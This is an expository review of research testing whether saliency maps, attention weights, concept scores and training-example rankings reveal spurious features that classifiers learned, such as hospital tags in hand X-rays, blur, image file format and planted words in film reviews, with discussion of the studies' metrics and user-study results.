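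The classifier used attention, a mechanism that gives each word a weight and uses the weights to combine the words' internal representations. People often read these weights as a measure of importance. The classifier reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Their average share of attention over eleven training runs was 10.3%.

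One plausible reason is that the classifier mixes information between neighbouring words before it computes the weights. The representation of "beer" may therefore already encode whether "the" or "a" came before it, so the classifier can use the article while attending to "beer".

The weights were also unstable across runs. In another version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label, while those in the second half were random. One classifier put almost all its attention on the informative articles, but the average over eleven runs was 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points, although every run exceeded 97% accuracy.

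Rationale models did much better. They first select some of the words and then classify the review from those words alone, so information can't leak in from the rest. In the simple version of the task, nearly all of them selected the articles almost perfectly. But the researchers knew what share of the words were articles and had set the models to select a similar share, between 7% and 15%. When half the articles were random, the models also selected some of the random ones, which a reader would have taken for evidence.

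### Can newer methods name the property?

One remedy is to let the explanation method assign importance to the property itself. In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues did this for lightness by using each pixel's hue, lightness and saturation instead of its red, green and blue values. They darkened half of the animal photographs in a training set and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. The network learned to rely on this difference, so its score fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer matched the label (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

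Four of the five methods mostly gave lightness a larger share of the importance in bright test images and a smaller share in dark ones, whether or not the network had learned to use lightness. The exception was Deconvolution, an older method that traces a network's responses back to the pixels. It gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and brightened images, but only for the networks that had learned the correlation. A suitable unit therefore solves the problem of format, but most of these methods still produced incorrect results when using it.

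Other methods explain images using richer units than pixels. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) scores wavelet coefficients, each of which describes detail of a certain fineness at a certain place. Blur removes fine detail, so reliance on blur should show up in the fine coefficients, though a user would still have to work out that "fine detail in the surroundings" means blur. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) divides the image into shapes and names each by its size and geometry, such as "small circle" or "large elongated structure". Its vocabulary has six kinds of shape and eight sizes, but no term for hue or blur.

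TextCAM, the method of Zhao and colleagues, adds words to a Grad-CAM map. For each internal channel of the network, it collects the images that activate the channel most and least. It then uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space, to find what distinguishes the two groups. It combines the channels according to their weight in the map and picks the words that fit best. For the cubes and balls, it named the right property in all 100 test images for each classifier, giving "cube" or "ball" for the shape classifier and "red" or "blue" for the colour classifier.

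This is a real advance on two identical heatmaps, but the method chose from only six words, and the correct one was always among them. With a longer list, a user could learn of a colour she hadn't suspected, but not of a property that nobody had listed. The researchers also knew that colour was the problem when they repaired their shape classifier, and they used colour labels to find the channels to switch off.

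Counterfactual images do not need word lists. If making the bird redder is the only alteration that changes the prediction, the user can see it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that good counterfactuals are hard to generate because the change must not be too subtle and each image should ideally alter a single concept. In Sixt and colleagues' study, counterfactual images gave people no clear advantage.

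Some distributed features are invisible. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of AI-generated product photographs that scored 0.9999 out of 1 on held-out images. The real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs, and the two formats compress images differently. After the researchers converted the generated test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254.

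Kuturin and colleagues repaired the detector by giving both classes the same final compression, then tested 15 attribution methods on it by blurring the regions highlighted in each method's map. On fully generated images, eight of the methods found regions that affected the output more than random ones did, but none of the eight was a variant of Grad-CAM. Because the maps explained the repaired detector, the test doesn't show whether they would have revealed the original detector's reliance on file format. That seems unlikely, since compression leaves traces all over the frame. The researchers found the fault by converting the files, which they knew to try because earlier research had found the same bias in other collections of generated images.

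## A hospital tag, stripes and blur in hand X-rays

To score a heatmap, Zhou and colleagues needed to know where the planted feature was, so their experiments measured how well explanations confirm a suspected feature. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues also tried to measure how well explanations help discover an unknown one. They compared all three kinds of explanation between flawed and clean models, on images with and without a planted feature.

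### The datasets and the models

The main dataset has 12,282 training X-rays of children's hands, from a 2017 competition held by the Radiological Society of North America. The network classifies each hand into one of five stages of bone maturity, from infancy to post-puberty, a task radiologists do routinely. A second dataset has 5,778 training X-rays of knees, with arthritis graded from 0 to 4. The third has photographs of the ten dog breeds from the 2020 study, without the pasted backgrounds.

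The researchers added one of three features to the images: a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of paired vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. The feature appeared in only one class, which for the hand X-rays was pre-puberty. In the tag version, every pre-puberty hand had a tag and no other hand did.

They used a small network and ResNet-50, a common larger one. For each condition, they trained five models with different random seeds and averaged the results. The seed sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training images, so models that differ only in seed still end up with different weights.

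The spurious score, with its cut-offs of 0.85 for flawed models and 0.1 for clean ones, has this exact definition for a feature $c$ and the class $j$ that it goes with:

$$SC_{c,j}(f) = P\big(f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the class that the model predicts for image $x$, and $x + c$ is the same image with the feature added. Hands that the model already labels as pre-puberty drop out, because they can't switch to a label they already have.

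The 2020 study had no such test. In the 2022 study, the tag had to change the class a model gave a hand, despite the hand's bones, so the flawed models definitely relied on the tag. They may also have used the bones. The tag can fail to change the class for up to 15% of hands, and on a real pre-puberty hand with a tag, the tag and the bones indicate the same class.

### Four comparisons on one hand

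Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps for two copies of a hand X-ray, one with the tag pasted on and one without. A flawed model and a clean model each produce a heatmap for each copy, which gives four maps. A fifth map is the ideal one for the flawed model on the tagged copy, with all the weight on the tag. They defined four measures, each the structural similarity between two of these five maps. The last column gives each measure's average for gradient maps on the hand dataset.

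| Measure | One map | The other map | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection (K-SSD) | Flawed model, tagged copy | Ideal map | 0.65 |
| Cause for concern (CCM) | Flawed model, untagged copy | Clean model, untagged copy | 0.37 |
| False alarm (FAM) | Clean model, tagged copy | Flawed model, tagged copy | 0.51 |
| False alarm against ground truth (FAM-GT) | Clean model, tagged copy | Ideal map | 0.56 |

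K-SSD should be high, since it measures whether the flawed model's map highlights the tag when the tag is there. The two false-alarm measures should be low, because a user may reject a clean model if its map of the tagged hand looks like the flawed model's map or like a map that highlights only the tag.

CCM represents the case where a user doesn't know about the tag and has only X-rays without it. If the two models' maps of the untagged hand look alike, she can't tell from them that anything is wrong, so a high CCM means that the method fails.

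### Clean models' maps of the tag

The researchers tested gradient maps, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. Guided Backprop traces the gradient back through the network but discards negative values at each layer. Each cell below shows K-SSD first and FAM-GT second, both for the tag.

| Map | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
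| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

K-SSD ranges from 0.47 to 0.88, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude from this that the maps point to a visible feature when the user already knows of it. But FAM-GT, which ranges from 0.41 to 0.81, is often almost as high as K-SSD. Integrated Gradients separates the flawed models from the clean ones by 0.21 on the hands, while SmoothGrad separates them by 0.01 on the knees. On the dogs, the clean models' gradient maps match the ideal map of a flawed model better than the flawed models' own gradient maps do.

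No single cut-off would work across the datasets. A user who treated 0.6 as the sign of a flawed model would reject every clean dog model and, with three of the four methods, accept the flawed knee models. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps highlight the tag even when the model doesn't rely on it. Clark and colleagues found much the same with watermarks. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it, unless the user also knows what a clean model's map would look like.

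FAM-GT has two weaknesses as a measure of this problem. First, a clean model may respond to the tag a little. The tag may change its prediction for up to 10% of hands, and a gradient map also records score changes too small to change a prediction. Nauta and colleagues' control classifier reacted to coloured patches it had never seen in training, and a tag could have a similar effect. In that case, the map would correctly give the tag some weight, but the user would be wrong to conclude that the model relies on it.

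Second, the ideal map is dark almost everywhere, so any other mostly dark map will agree with it over most of the image, whether or not the tag is bright. The share of attribution inside the tag, the measure Zhou and colleagues used, would have shown more directly how strongly each map highlights the tag.

Guided Backprop has the highest K-SSD on all three datasets, but also the highest FAM and FAM-GT. One possible reason is that its maps depend more on the picture than on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reports that replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, changed the gradient maps but not the Guided Backprop maps. A method that outlines crisp letters regardless of what the network has learned would score high on all three measures.

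However, the evidence on this point is mixed. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. After they randomised the whole network, Guided Backprop's maps resembled the originals less than maps of two different X-rays resembled each other.

### Two sets of figures for blur

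For blur, the ideal map gives all its weight to the background, and K-SSD is only 0.13 to 0.35. All twelve values are lower than the lowest value for the tag. Guided Backprop's score on the hand X-rays falls from 0.81 to 0.13, as expected, because the method follows edges and blurring removes them. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that all the methods are poor at showing reliance on blur, even to a user who suspects it.

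A large ideal region doesn't necessarily lower the score. In the 2020 study, the stricter ideal map also covered the whole background, and the same four methods scored between 0.58 and 0.70 against it, though with different images and a different network.

But the appendix to the 2022 paper has a second table for the blurred hands, with much higher values. The similarities to ground truth are 0.70 for gradient maps, 0.84 for SmoothGrad, 0.49 for Integrated Gradients and 0.92 for Guided Backprop. The paper labels this quantity "SISM-GT" but never defines it. It may be K-SSD, given its name and how close its values are to K-SSD in the matching table for the tag. If so, the two sets of blur figures can't both be right, and the higher set would overturn the conclusion about blur.

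A table in the 2020 paper by Adebayo and colleagues points to a likely explanation. The table covers the experiment with the clothing and digit networks, and its first four similarity values nearly match those for the blurred hands, although the last two columns are for different methods.

| Experiment | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing pictures, 2020 | 0.70 (gradient) | 0.54 (SmoothGrad) | 0.49 (SmoothGrad squared) | 0.92 (VarGrad) |
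| Blurred hands, 2022 | 0.70 (gradient) | 0.84 (SmoothGrad) | 0.49 (Integrated Gradients) | 0.92 (Guided Backprop) |

The 2022 table for the tag also contains the row 0.0013, 0.00088, 0.07, 0.37, which differs in only one number from the row 0.0013, 0.00088, 0.37, 0.37 in the 2020 table. The 2022 table for the stripes shares a row of four standard errors with the 2020 table. So many matches between unrelated experiments are unlikely to be chance. Someone probably used the old table as a template and left some of its numbers in place.

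That is an inference, but it is strong enough to set the higher blur figures aside. The range of 0.13 to 0.35 also agrees with the paper's text on blur. The same doubt applies to the stripes, because their figures appear only in one of these appendix tables. According to the text, the stripe results were similar to the tag results.

### Concepts, training images and segments

For the concept test on hands, Adebayo and colleagues chose six regions that radiologists inspect to judge bone age: three rows of finger joints, the two forearm bones and the wrist. A radiologist marked the regions, giving 325 example images per concept. The researchers then compared the concept scores of flawed and clean models with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution.

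When the concept tested was the tag or the stripes, the flawed models' scores differed significantly from the clean models', but they did not when the concept was blur itself. The concept test also raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, since the clean models' scores showed no sign of reliance on the planted features.

With only the six clinical concepts, the test found no significant difference for any planted feature. Adebayo and colleagues take this to mean that the two kinds of model score very similarly on those concepts. The result doesn't establish that, and they don't report how large a difference the test could have detected. This matters little in practice, because even if the flawed model had a noticeably lower score for the wrist, a user couldn't infer from it that the model relied on a hospital tag.

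Only training-point ranking gave a positive result for blur. When a test image contained the planted tag, stripes or blur, the top-ranked training images included more with the same feature for the flawed models than for the clean ones. Ranking may handle blur better because it shows whole images instead of reducing the blur to a highlighted region. The user must still notice that the images are blurred and suspect that this matters.

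The usual way to score a ranking could falsely reassure her. The *identical class metric* is the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image, and a high share is taken to mean that the model has learned the class well. But in the tagged training set, every pre-puberty hand has a tag and no other hand does, so for a pre-puberty test image, the share of top images in the right class equals the share with a tag. If that share rises from 70% to 95%, the model seems to have learned pre-puberty better when it has actually learned the tag. Adebayo and colleagues found that the metric improved for flawed models on both the hand and knee data, and they warn that it can give false confidence.

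The rankings also describe the networks only approximately, because the linear imitations' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the original networks' outputs.

A method called ACE is meant to find concepts without a person naming them. It cuts images into segments, groups similar segments together and runs the concept test on each group. Adebayo and colleagues checked the segmentation on images with planted features. It isolated the tag in 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

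Isolating the tag in 25% of tagged X-rays might be enough for ACE to find it. Forty tagged X-rays would yield about ten similar segments containing just the tag, and these might form a group that a user would recognise. The paper reports no test of the later steps, so it's unclear whether this would happen. Blur has no outline for the segmentation to follow, so ACE is unlikely to find it however many images it processes.

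### What the user has to know

| Method | What the user must supply | What she must then notice |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | An image with the feature, and the class that the feature points to | That the highlighted region is not legitimate evidence |
| Concept test | The feature itself, with example images, and the class | Only whether the score is high, since she has already named the feature |
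| Training-point ranking | A test image with the feature | What the top-ranked images have in common |
| ACE | Images with the feature, in which segmentation can isolate it | That one of the groups shows something irrelevant to the task |

Only the concept test strictly requires her to think of the feature first. With attribution and ranking, she could choose a tagged X-ray by accident. If the five stages are equally common and every pre-puberty X-ray has a tag, she has an 89% chance of finding at least one tagged hand among ten random X-rays ($1 - 0.8^{10}$). She will usually map the right class too, because a flawed model labels most tagged hands as pre-puberty and she would naturally ask for a map of the predicted class.

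So an unknown feature may well be present in the images that a user inspects. CCM doesn't cover this case, because it compares maps only for images without the feature. It therefore suits an auditor who tests one hospital's model on another hospital's X-rays better than the engineer in the original example, whose test images carry the same tags as the training images. Adebayo and colleagues ran a separate study with 200 participants on whether people would notice a feature like the tag and object to it.

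### Do the maps of flawed models look different?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from CCM that the maps don't indicate reliance on the tag or the stripes when the user doesn't know of them. The Guided Backprop results fit this conclusion, since its maps of flawed and clean models had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75 in the tag experiments. But the other three methods scored only 0.32 to 0.42, and the paper's scale counts 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity. The values for blur were even lower, at 0.22 to 0.38. So with most methods, the flawed models' maps of ordinary images looked quite different from the clean models' maps.

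High similarity would show that the maps can't help a user, but low similarity isn't enough to show that the methods work. One reason is that the engineer has no clean model for comparison. She has to decide whether a single map of an untagged hand looks wrong.

The two maps may also differ for a reason unrelated to the tag, since two clean models trained from different seeds will produce somewhat different maps of the same hand. To interpret CCM, we need to know how similar the maps from clean models are. The average CCM for gradient maps on the hands was 0.37. If two clean models also have an average similarity of 0.37, the flawed model's maps differ from clean ones no more than clean maps differ from each other, and CCM gives no sign of the tag. If the clean models' similarity is 0.80, learning the tag has changed the maps a great deal, and an auditor with several clean models for comparison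 might see that something was wrong.

The paper doesn't report this comparison, although the researchers could have computed it from the ten pairs among their five clean models, without training anything new.

Arun and colleagues, who include Julius Adebayo, had already made a similar comparison on chest X-rays, using two networks of the same type trained from different starting weights. The similarity between the two networks' SmoothGrad maps was 0.176 for one disease and 0.270 for another. SmoothGrad's CCM for the tag was 0.33 to 0.41, so the maps from flawed and clean models in the 2022 study were more alike than the maps from these two ordinary networks. If the hand models varied as much from seed to seed, chance would account for the low CCM, and Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion would stand.

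But borrowing a baseline from another experiment is risky. In the same chest X-ray study, XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, reached 0.643 and 0.836. *Signal or noise*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, reports an average correlation of 0.82 between SmoothGrad maps from different starting weights, the highest of the methods tested, but SmoothGrad had the lowest similarity in Arun and colleagues' study. The two studies used different measures on different kinds of data, so their figures aren't directly comparable, and they give no reason to expect a particular baseline for hand X-rays.

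How closely saliency maps agree also depends on the type of network. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared maps from glaucoma networks of the same design trained on different portions of the data. The median correlation was generally between 0 and 0.25 for two of the designs and higher for the other two, one of which was ResNet-50.

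The paper's scale doesn't provide the missing baseline either. Adebayo and colleagues justify it by noting that unrelated natural images have a similarity below 0.005, but two maps of the same hand can easily exceed that because they share the hand's outline. In the 2020 study, the clothing and digit networks were unrelated, yet their gradient maps of the same clothing pictures had a similarity of 0.70. The maps from the flawed and clean hand models, which did the same task, had about half that similarity. The same number can therefore mean different things for different pictures, so the baseline has to come from clean models run on the same X-rays.

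FAM has no such baseline either, but the difference between FAM and CCM is more informative because both use the same models. With the tag present, the similarity between flawed and clean models rose by 0.10 to 0.29 for the three methods other than Guided Backprop, and different seeds can't explain the rise. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps are more likely to raise a false alarm than to warn a user who has only untagged images.

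A planted feature can apparently make two maps more alike even when neither highlights it. Similarity also rose by 0.06 to 0.23 with blur, although the flawed models' maps barely matched the blurred region. The rise with the tag therefore may not mean that both maps highlight the tag. The conclusion about false alarms also treats low similarity on untagged images as a failure to warn. Whether that is right again depends on how much clean models differ from one another.

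Later researchers accounted for variation between seeds. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) treats it as a known property of attribution maps and reports retraining the models from several seeds to check that its measures remained stable. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) directly criticised the 2022 measures and trained 100 flawed and 100 clean models for each planted feature, all from different starting weights.

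## Two hundred people judge flawed and clean models

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate flawed and clean models with the help of explanations, because we can't infer from the similarity between two heatmaps what a person would conclude from them. They told one group about potential spurious features and didn't tell the other, to compare how people manage with and without a suspicion to confirm.

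### Participants and task

The task resembled the one in the earlier study with 54 people. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment, and gave a reason. This time the planted feature was the tag, the stripes or the blur instead of a pasted background. Adebayo and colleagues don't state which of the three the flawed model relied on, but they describe the study's one success as applying to visible features, which suggests the tag or the stripes.

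The researchers randomly assigned people to the informed or the blinded group. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, concept-test scores, training-point rankings or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. Two groups, four kinds of display and two kinds of model make 16 conditions.

Of the 200 participants, 30 were machine-learning researchers, 21 were practitioners, 50 reported major familiarity with the field, 47 had limited familiarity, and 52 had none. The paper's introduction calls the participants practitioners, but a quarter of them were new to the subject. The published medians cover all participants together, so they don't show whether the 51 researchers and practitioners did better than the rest.

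### What the blinded participants may have seen

The researchers don't warn blinded participants about the spurious feature, but an explanation can still reveal it. This is most likely with the concept test, because someone has to choose the concepts, and in this study the researchers did. For the dogs they used floppy ears, erect ears, head type and colour. Crowd workers marked which of these they saw in one picture of each breed, and the researchers applied the answers to the whole breed.

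Adebayo and colleagues don't say whether the blinded participants' charts listed only these concepts. Their sample chart for the hand X-rays shows the planted features next to the finger joints and the wrist. If the dog charts did the same, a blinded participant could have seen a bar for "tag" beside the one for "floppy ears". The researchers would already have named the tag for her, and she would only have had to find it odd that it mattered to a dog's breed. If the charts listed only ears, heads and colours, she would have had to suspect a tag from the scores of unrelated concepts. On the hand X-rays, such scores didn't differ significantly between flawed and clean models.

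Heatmaps and rankings similarly depend on the photographs, and the paper doesn't specify whether the participants' photographs contained the planted feature. Blinded participants had a fair chance of noticing the feature if it was present, perhaps even without an explanation. If it was absent, their task was harder, like that of an auditor whose test images come from another hospital.

### The sixteen medians

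| Explanation | Blinded, clean model | Blinded, flawed model | Informed, clean model | Informed, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| Concept test | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Training-point ranking | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. This is most likely a difference from the control in the same column, since the researchers compared each explanation's mean rating with the control's.

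Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led blinded participants to conclusively reject the flawed model, and that informed participants rejected it only with the concept test. That is right if rejection means a median below 3. But they also write that none of the methods was effective for blinded participants, which the table doesn't quite support. Blinded participants who saw only predictions gave both models a median of 4. With SmoothGrad or the concept test, the clean model's median was still 4, but the flawed model's fell to 3. These explanations seem to have made participants doubt the flawed model more, though not enough to reject it.

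The rankings were less useful. Their median was 3 in all four columns, so blinded participants became less sure of both models and no better at telling them apart.

Informing participants lowered the concept test's median ratings for both models by one point, from 4 and 3 to 3 and 2. The flawed model counts as rejected because its rating crossed the midpoint of the scale. But the ratings would have fallen the same way if participants had become more suspicious of every model, so the test's success with informed participants is weaker than it looks.

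The control complicates this reading, however. Informed people without explanations preferred the wrong model, giving the flawed one 4 and the clean one 3. Those with concept scores also gave the clean model 3, but gave the flawed one only 2, so the scores seem to have helped informed people tell the models apart. The warning made people more cautious, but it didn't widen the gap between the two models for those with scores. If the blinded participants' charts already named the planted feature, the warning would have added little information.

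Oddly, informed people without explanations preferred the flawed model. If the photographs contained the planted feature, the flawed model had an extra cue and may have made fewer visible mistakes. The difference may instead be due to chance.

### What a median leaves out

Suppose that 25 people rate a model, 13 of them answering 4 and 12 answering 3. The median is the thirteenth rating in order, which is 4. If one person changes from 4 to 3, the median drops to 3, while the mean only moves from 3.52 to 3.48. (The real group sizes aren't in the paper, but 25 is what we'd get if the researchers had divided the 200 people evenly among the eight combinations of information and explanation, and everyone had rated both models.)

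Two groups with the same median can also answer very differently. If 13 of 25 people answer 3, the median is 3 whatever the other 12 answer. The mean is 2.04 if those 12 all answer 1 and 3.96 if they all answer 5.

Both problems seem to occur in the table. Blinded participants gave the clean model a median of 4 both with SmoothGrad and without an explanation, yet the researchers found a significant difference. Informed participants gave the flawed model a median of 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 without, but the difference wasn't significant. Most of the comparisons that matter here depend on a difference of one point, so the table is more useful for ruling out a large effect, such as nearly everyone rejecting the flawed model, than for measuring a small one.

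Even with a median of 3, as many as 12 people in a group of 25 could have noticed the fault and answered 1 or 2. If so, a company that asked three such testers and rejected a model if any of them objected would stop the flawed model about 86% of the time ($1 - 0.52^3$). Whether this is a good policy depends on how often the same testers object to clean models.

As in the 54-person study, the ratings don't show how many people found the planted feature. The participants' reasons could have shown this, but Adebayo and colleagues report only the ratings. If each person rated both a flawed and a clean model, the share who rated the clean one higher would also be more informative than a pair of medians.

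### How often do people suspect a sound model?

The clean model's median rating never fell below 3, so no more than half of the participants rejected it in any condition. But in the control condition, where participants saw no explanation, warning them about spurious features made them less confident in the clean model and not in the flawed one. The clean model's median fell from 4 to 3, which is neutral and so not yet a false alarm, while the flawed model's stayed at 4.

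The FAM scores, which compare clean and flawed models' maps of tagged images, suggested that heatmaps would cause more false alarms than the concept test, but the human ratings don't show this. SmoothGrad was the only display for which informed participants still gave the clean model a 4. They gave it a 3 with the concept test. Perhaps the participants never saw the clean model's map of a tagged photograph, which is the case FAM measures.

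A false-alarm rate requires a count of the people who called a clean model flawed, which medians don't provide. Many studies can't provide that count because they test only flawed models, so they can show only how many people miss a flaw. The husky study had only a biased classifier. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an experiment, with 83 people in three groups, that tested whether extra information such as accuracy statistics could persuade them that a biased model was fair and useful.

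*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) comes closer. Its participants saw visual explanations of a model that recommends whether to grant loans, and reported how biased it seemed and how much they trusted it. In one experiment the researchers made the model fairer to see whether a change in perceived bias would change trust. But a fairer model may still be unfair, so a participant who sees bias in it isn't necessarily wrong.

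*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) outlines a suitable design in which data scientists examine several models. The researchers know which models use spurious correlations and score the participants on how well they identify those models. If the set included enough clean models, the same answers would also give a false-alarm rate.

The cartoon-animal study by Sixt and colleagues measured something similar for single features. The researchers had expected the model to ignore two of the attributes, background colour and body posture, so marking either one as relevant looks like a false alarm.

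The model didn't ignore the background completely. Changing the background colour flipped 2.64% of its predictions, not much less than the 3.92% for the shape of the animals' blocks, which, unlike the background, correlated with the label in training. But a straight-line fit to the change in shape explained 31% of the variation in the model's response, while a fit to the change in background explained under 1%, so changing the background didn't consistently favour either animal. A participant who saw a prediction flip and marked the background as relevant would still have had some justification.

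### When most models are sound

The *hit rate* is the share of flawed models that people flag as flawed, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean models that they flag as flawed. None of these studies reports a false-alarm rate for whole clean models, so the figures below are invented. Suppose an auditor examines 100 models, 10 of them flawed, and has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 40%.

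| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Clean models | 36 | 54 | 90 |
| All models | 43 | 57 | 100 |

Only 7 of the 43 flags are right, or 16%. Before the audit, any given model had a 10% chance of being flawed, so a flag has told the auditor rather little. If $p$ is the share of models that are flawed, $h$ the hit rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

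$$\frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}.$$

The same auditor looks much better in a study with equal numbers of flawed and clean models. With 50 of each, she flags 35 flawed models and 20 clean ones, so 64% of her flags are right. Her ability hasn't changed, but flawed models are now five times as common.

When flawed models are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of flags that are correct more than catching every flawed model does. In the original example, catching all ten flawed models would raise that share only to 22% (10 of 46). Cutting the false-alarm rate to 10% while still missing three flawed models would raise it to 44% (7 of 16).

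If the auditor becomes more suspicious of all models, a smaller share of her flags may be correct. Suppose a warning raises both her rates by ten points, so that she flags 80% of flawed models and 50% of clean ones. She now catches one more flawed model but wrongly flags nine more clean ones, and the share of correct flags falls to 15%. In the concept test, the median ratings of both models fell by one point, which could reflect such a shift.

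False alarms do more harm if somebody acts on them without checking. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* proposes a procedure in which an expert reviews the concepts a model uses and marks each one to keep or remove. Retraining then reduces the model's reliance on the removed concepts. If the expert wrongly marked a bird's wing pattern as spurious, retraining would make the model rely less on legitimate evidence.

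A flag that names a feature is much easier to check than a low rating because it gives an auditor something specific to test. If she suspects a tag, for example, she can paste it into other images. For text, Ravuru and Srivastava have a quick first check that doesn't require editing anything. They take the training examples that contain a suspected cue but have a different label from the one it points to. A model that relies on the cue will still predict the cue's label unusually often on these examples, so they compare that rate with the rate on examples without the cue. For instance, if a model predicts "contradiction" for 15% of the non-contradictory pairs that contain "never" but for only 5% of those that don't, it may be relying on the word. A significance test limits how often a cue is flagged by chance alone.

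### Naming a planted word

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, did ask people to name the planted feature. They used film reviews, which the language model BERT classified as positive or negative, and planted three kinds of feature in the training data:

- **Adjectives.** They inserted one of six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "mysterious", into positive reviews.
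- **First names.** They replaced the names in positive reviews with one of six common ones, such as Jacob or Emma.
- **Pronouns.** They left male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones, and changed the rest to "they", "them" or "their".

In the test reviews these words no longer matched the label, so a model that relied on them would make mistakes.

Nine graduate students with experience of similar models each did three tasks. Each student saw every kind of planted feature and every kind of explanation once, paired at random. In each task, they saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified and had to name the words most likely to have been planted and the label that went with each. They could also type in their own text to see how the model responded.

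The first explanation, a training-point ranking, showed the most influential training reviews. The second, Integrated Gradients, highlighted words in the misclassified review. The third combined the two approaches by finding influential training reviews and highlighting the words that seemed to make them influential. If $I(x_t, x_i)$ is the influence of training review $x_i$ on the prediction for test review $x_t$, one way to find these words is to compute the gradient of $I$ with respect to the words of $x_i$.

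| Explanation | Accuracy in naming the planted words | Average number of inputs tried | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-point ranking | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Combined method | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

The students almost always knew which label a planted word went with, so the hard part was finding the words. With rankings, they nearly always failed to find them. Nine people would average 3.7% if one of them named two of six planted words and the other eight named none. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report that most students gave up early with the rankings, which they attribute to the effort of reading whole reviews to guess what made them influential. This fits the dog study, where rankings made blinded people less sure of both models but didn't help them choose between the two. A shared adjective in a stack of film reviews is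 also harder to spot than a shared tag in a row of photographs, which people can see at a glance.

These students knew far more than a blinded participant would. The researchers had told them that the training labels correlated with the presence or absence of specific words. The model had misclassified every review they saw, so they also knew it was failing. They didn't have to decide whether it was flawed, and there was no clean model they could mistake for a flawed one. Even with this help, they found fewer than half of the planted words with the best explanation.

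With only nine students, the gap between 31.6% and 47.0% could easily be chance, though the gap between either figure and 3.7% is harder to attribute to chance. The students also tried more inputs with the more successful explanations. Highlighted words may have given them ideas to test, but the extra testing itself may explain some of their success. A group that could query the model without any explanation would have helped to separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of testing.

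The researchers had a similar experience when they looked for unknown features themselves. They trained a classifier on tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic, and examined its errors. They saw no obvious anomaly in the influential training tweets. When they instead collected the most important words across many misclassified tweets, leaving out known hate speech terms, the combined method returned "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is".

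They checked these by masking each one. Masking "!" changed 7.6% of the predictions and masking "white" changed 33.3%, compared with 1.8% for a random word. They therefore discovered the features in natural data and then confirmed that the model uses them. But the check shows only that the model relies on these words, not that they are spurious. "White trash" is a real insult, so "white" and "trash", two of the six words, may be partly legitimate evidence. The exclamation mark is a better candidate for a spurious feature.

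Pezeshkpour and colleagues also ran an automatic test with a known feature. Some film reviews contain a rating such as "8/10", and changing it to the opposite extreme flipped 38% of the model's predictions. They measured how often an explanation's top five words included a number from 1 to 10. The ranking, which cannot favour one word over another, scored 0%. Integrated Gradients scored 78% and the combined method 98%.

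The three explanations rank in the same order as in the user study, but the combined method's 98% is about twice the students' success rate with it. Some of the difference must come from the features, since a single rating is easier to find than six adjectives. The scoring rule also raises the figure, because a program that checks for numbers counts a success even if the rating is listed fifth, after four ordinary words. A student who doesn't know what the researchers planted has to decide which of the five to suspect.

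## Measuring whether explanations of flawed and clean models differ

The film-review study suggests that people can miss evidence in an explanation. When a spurious feature is unknown, it would help to know whether explanations contain any evidence of it. If explanations of flawed models differ consistently from those of clean models, software might detect the difference even when people don't notice it.

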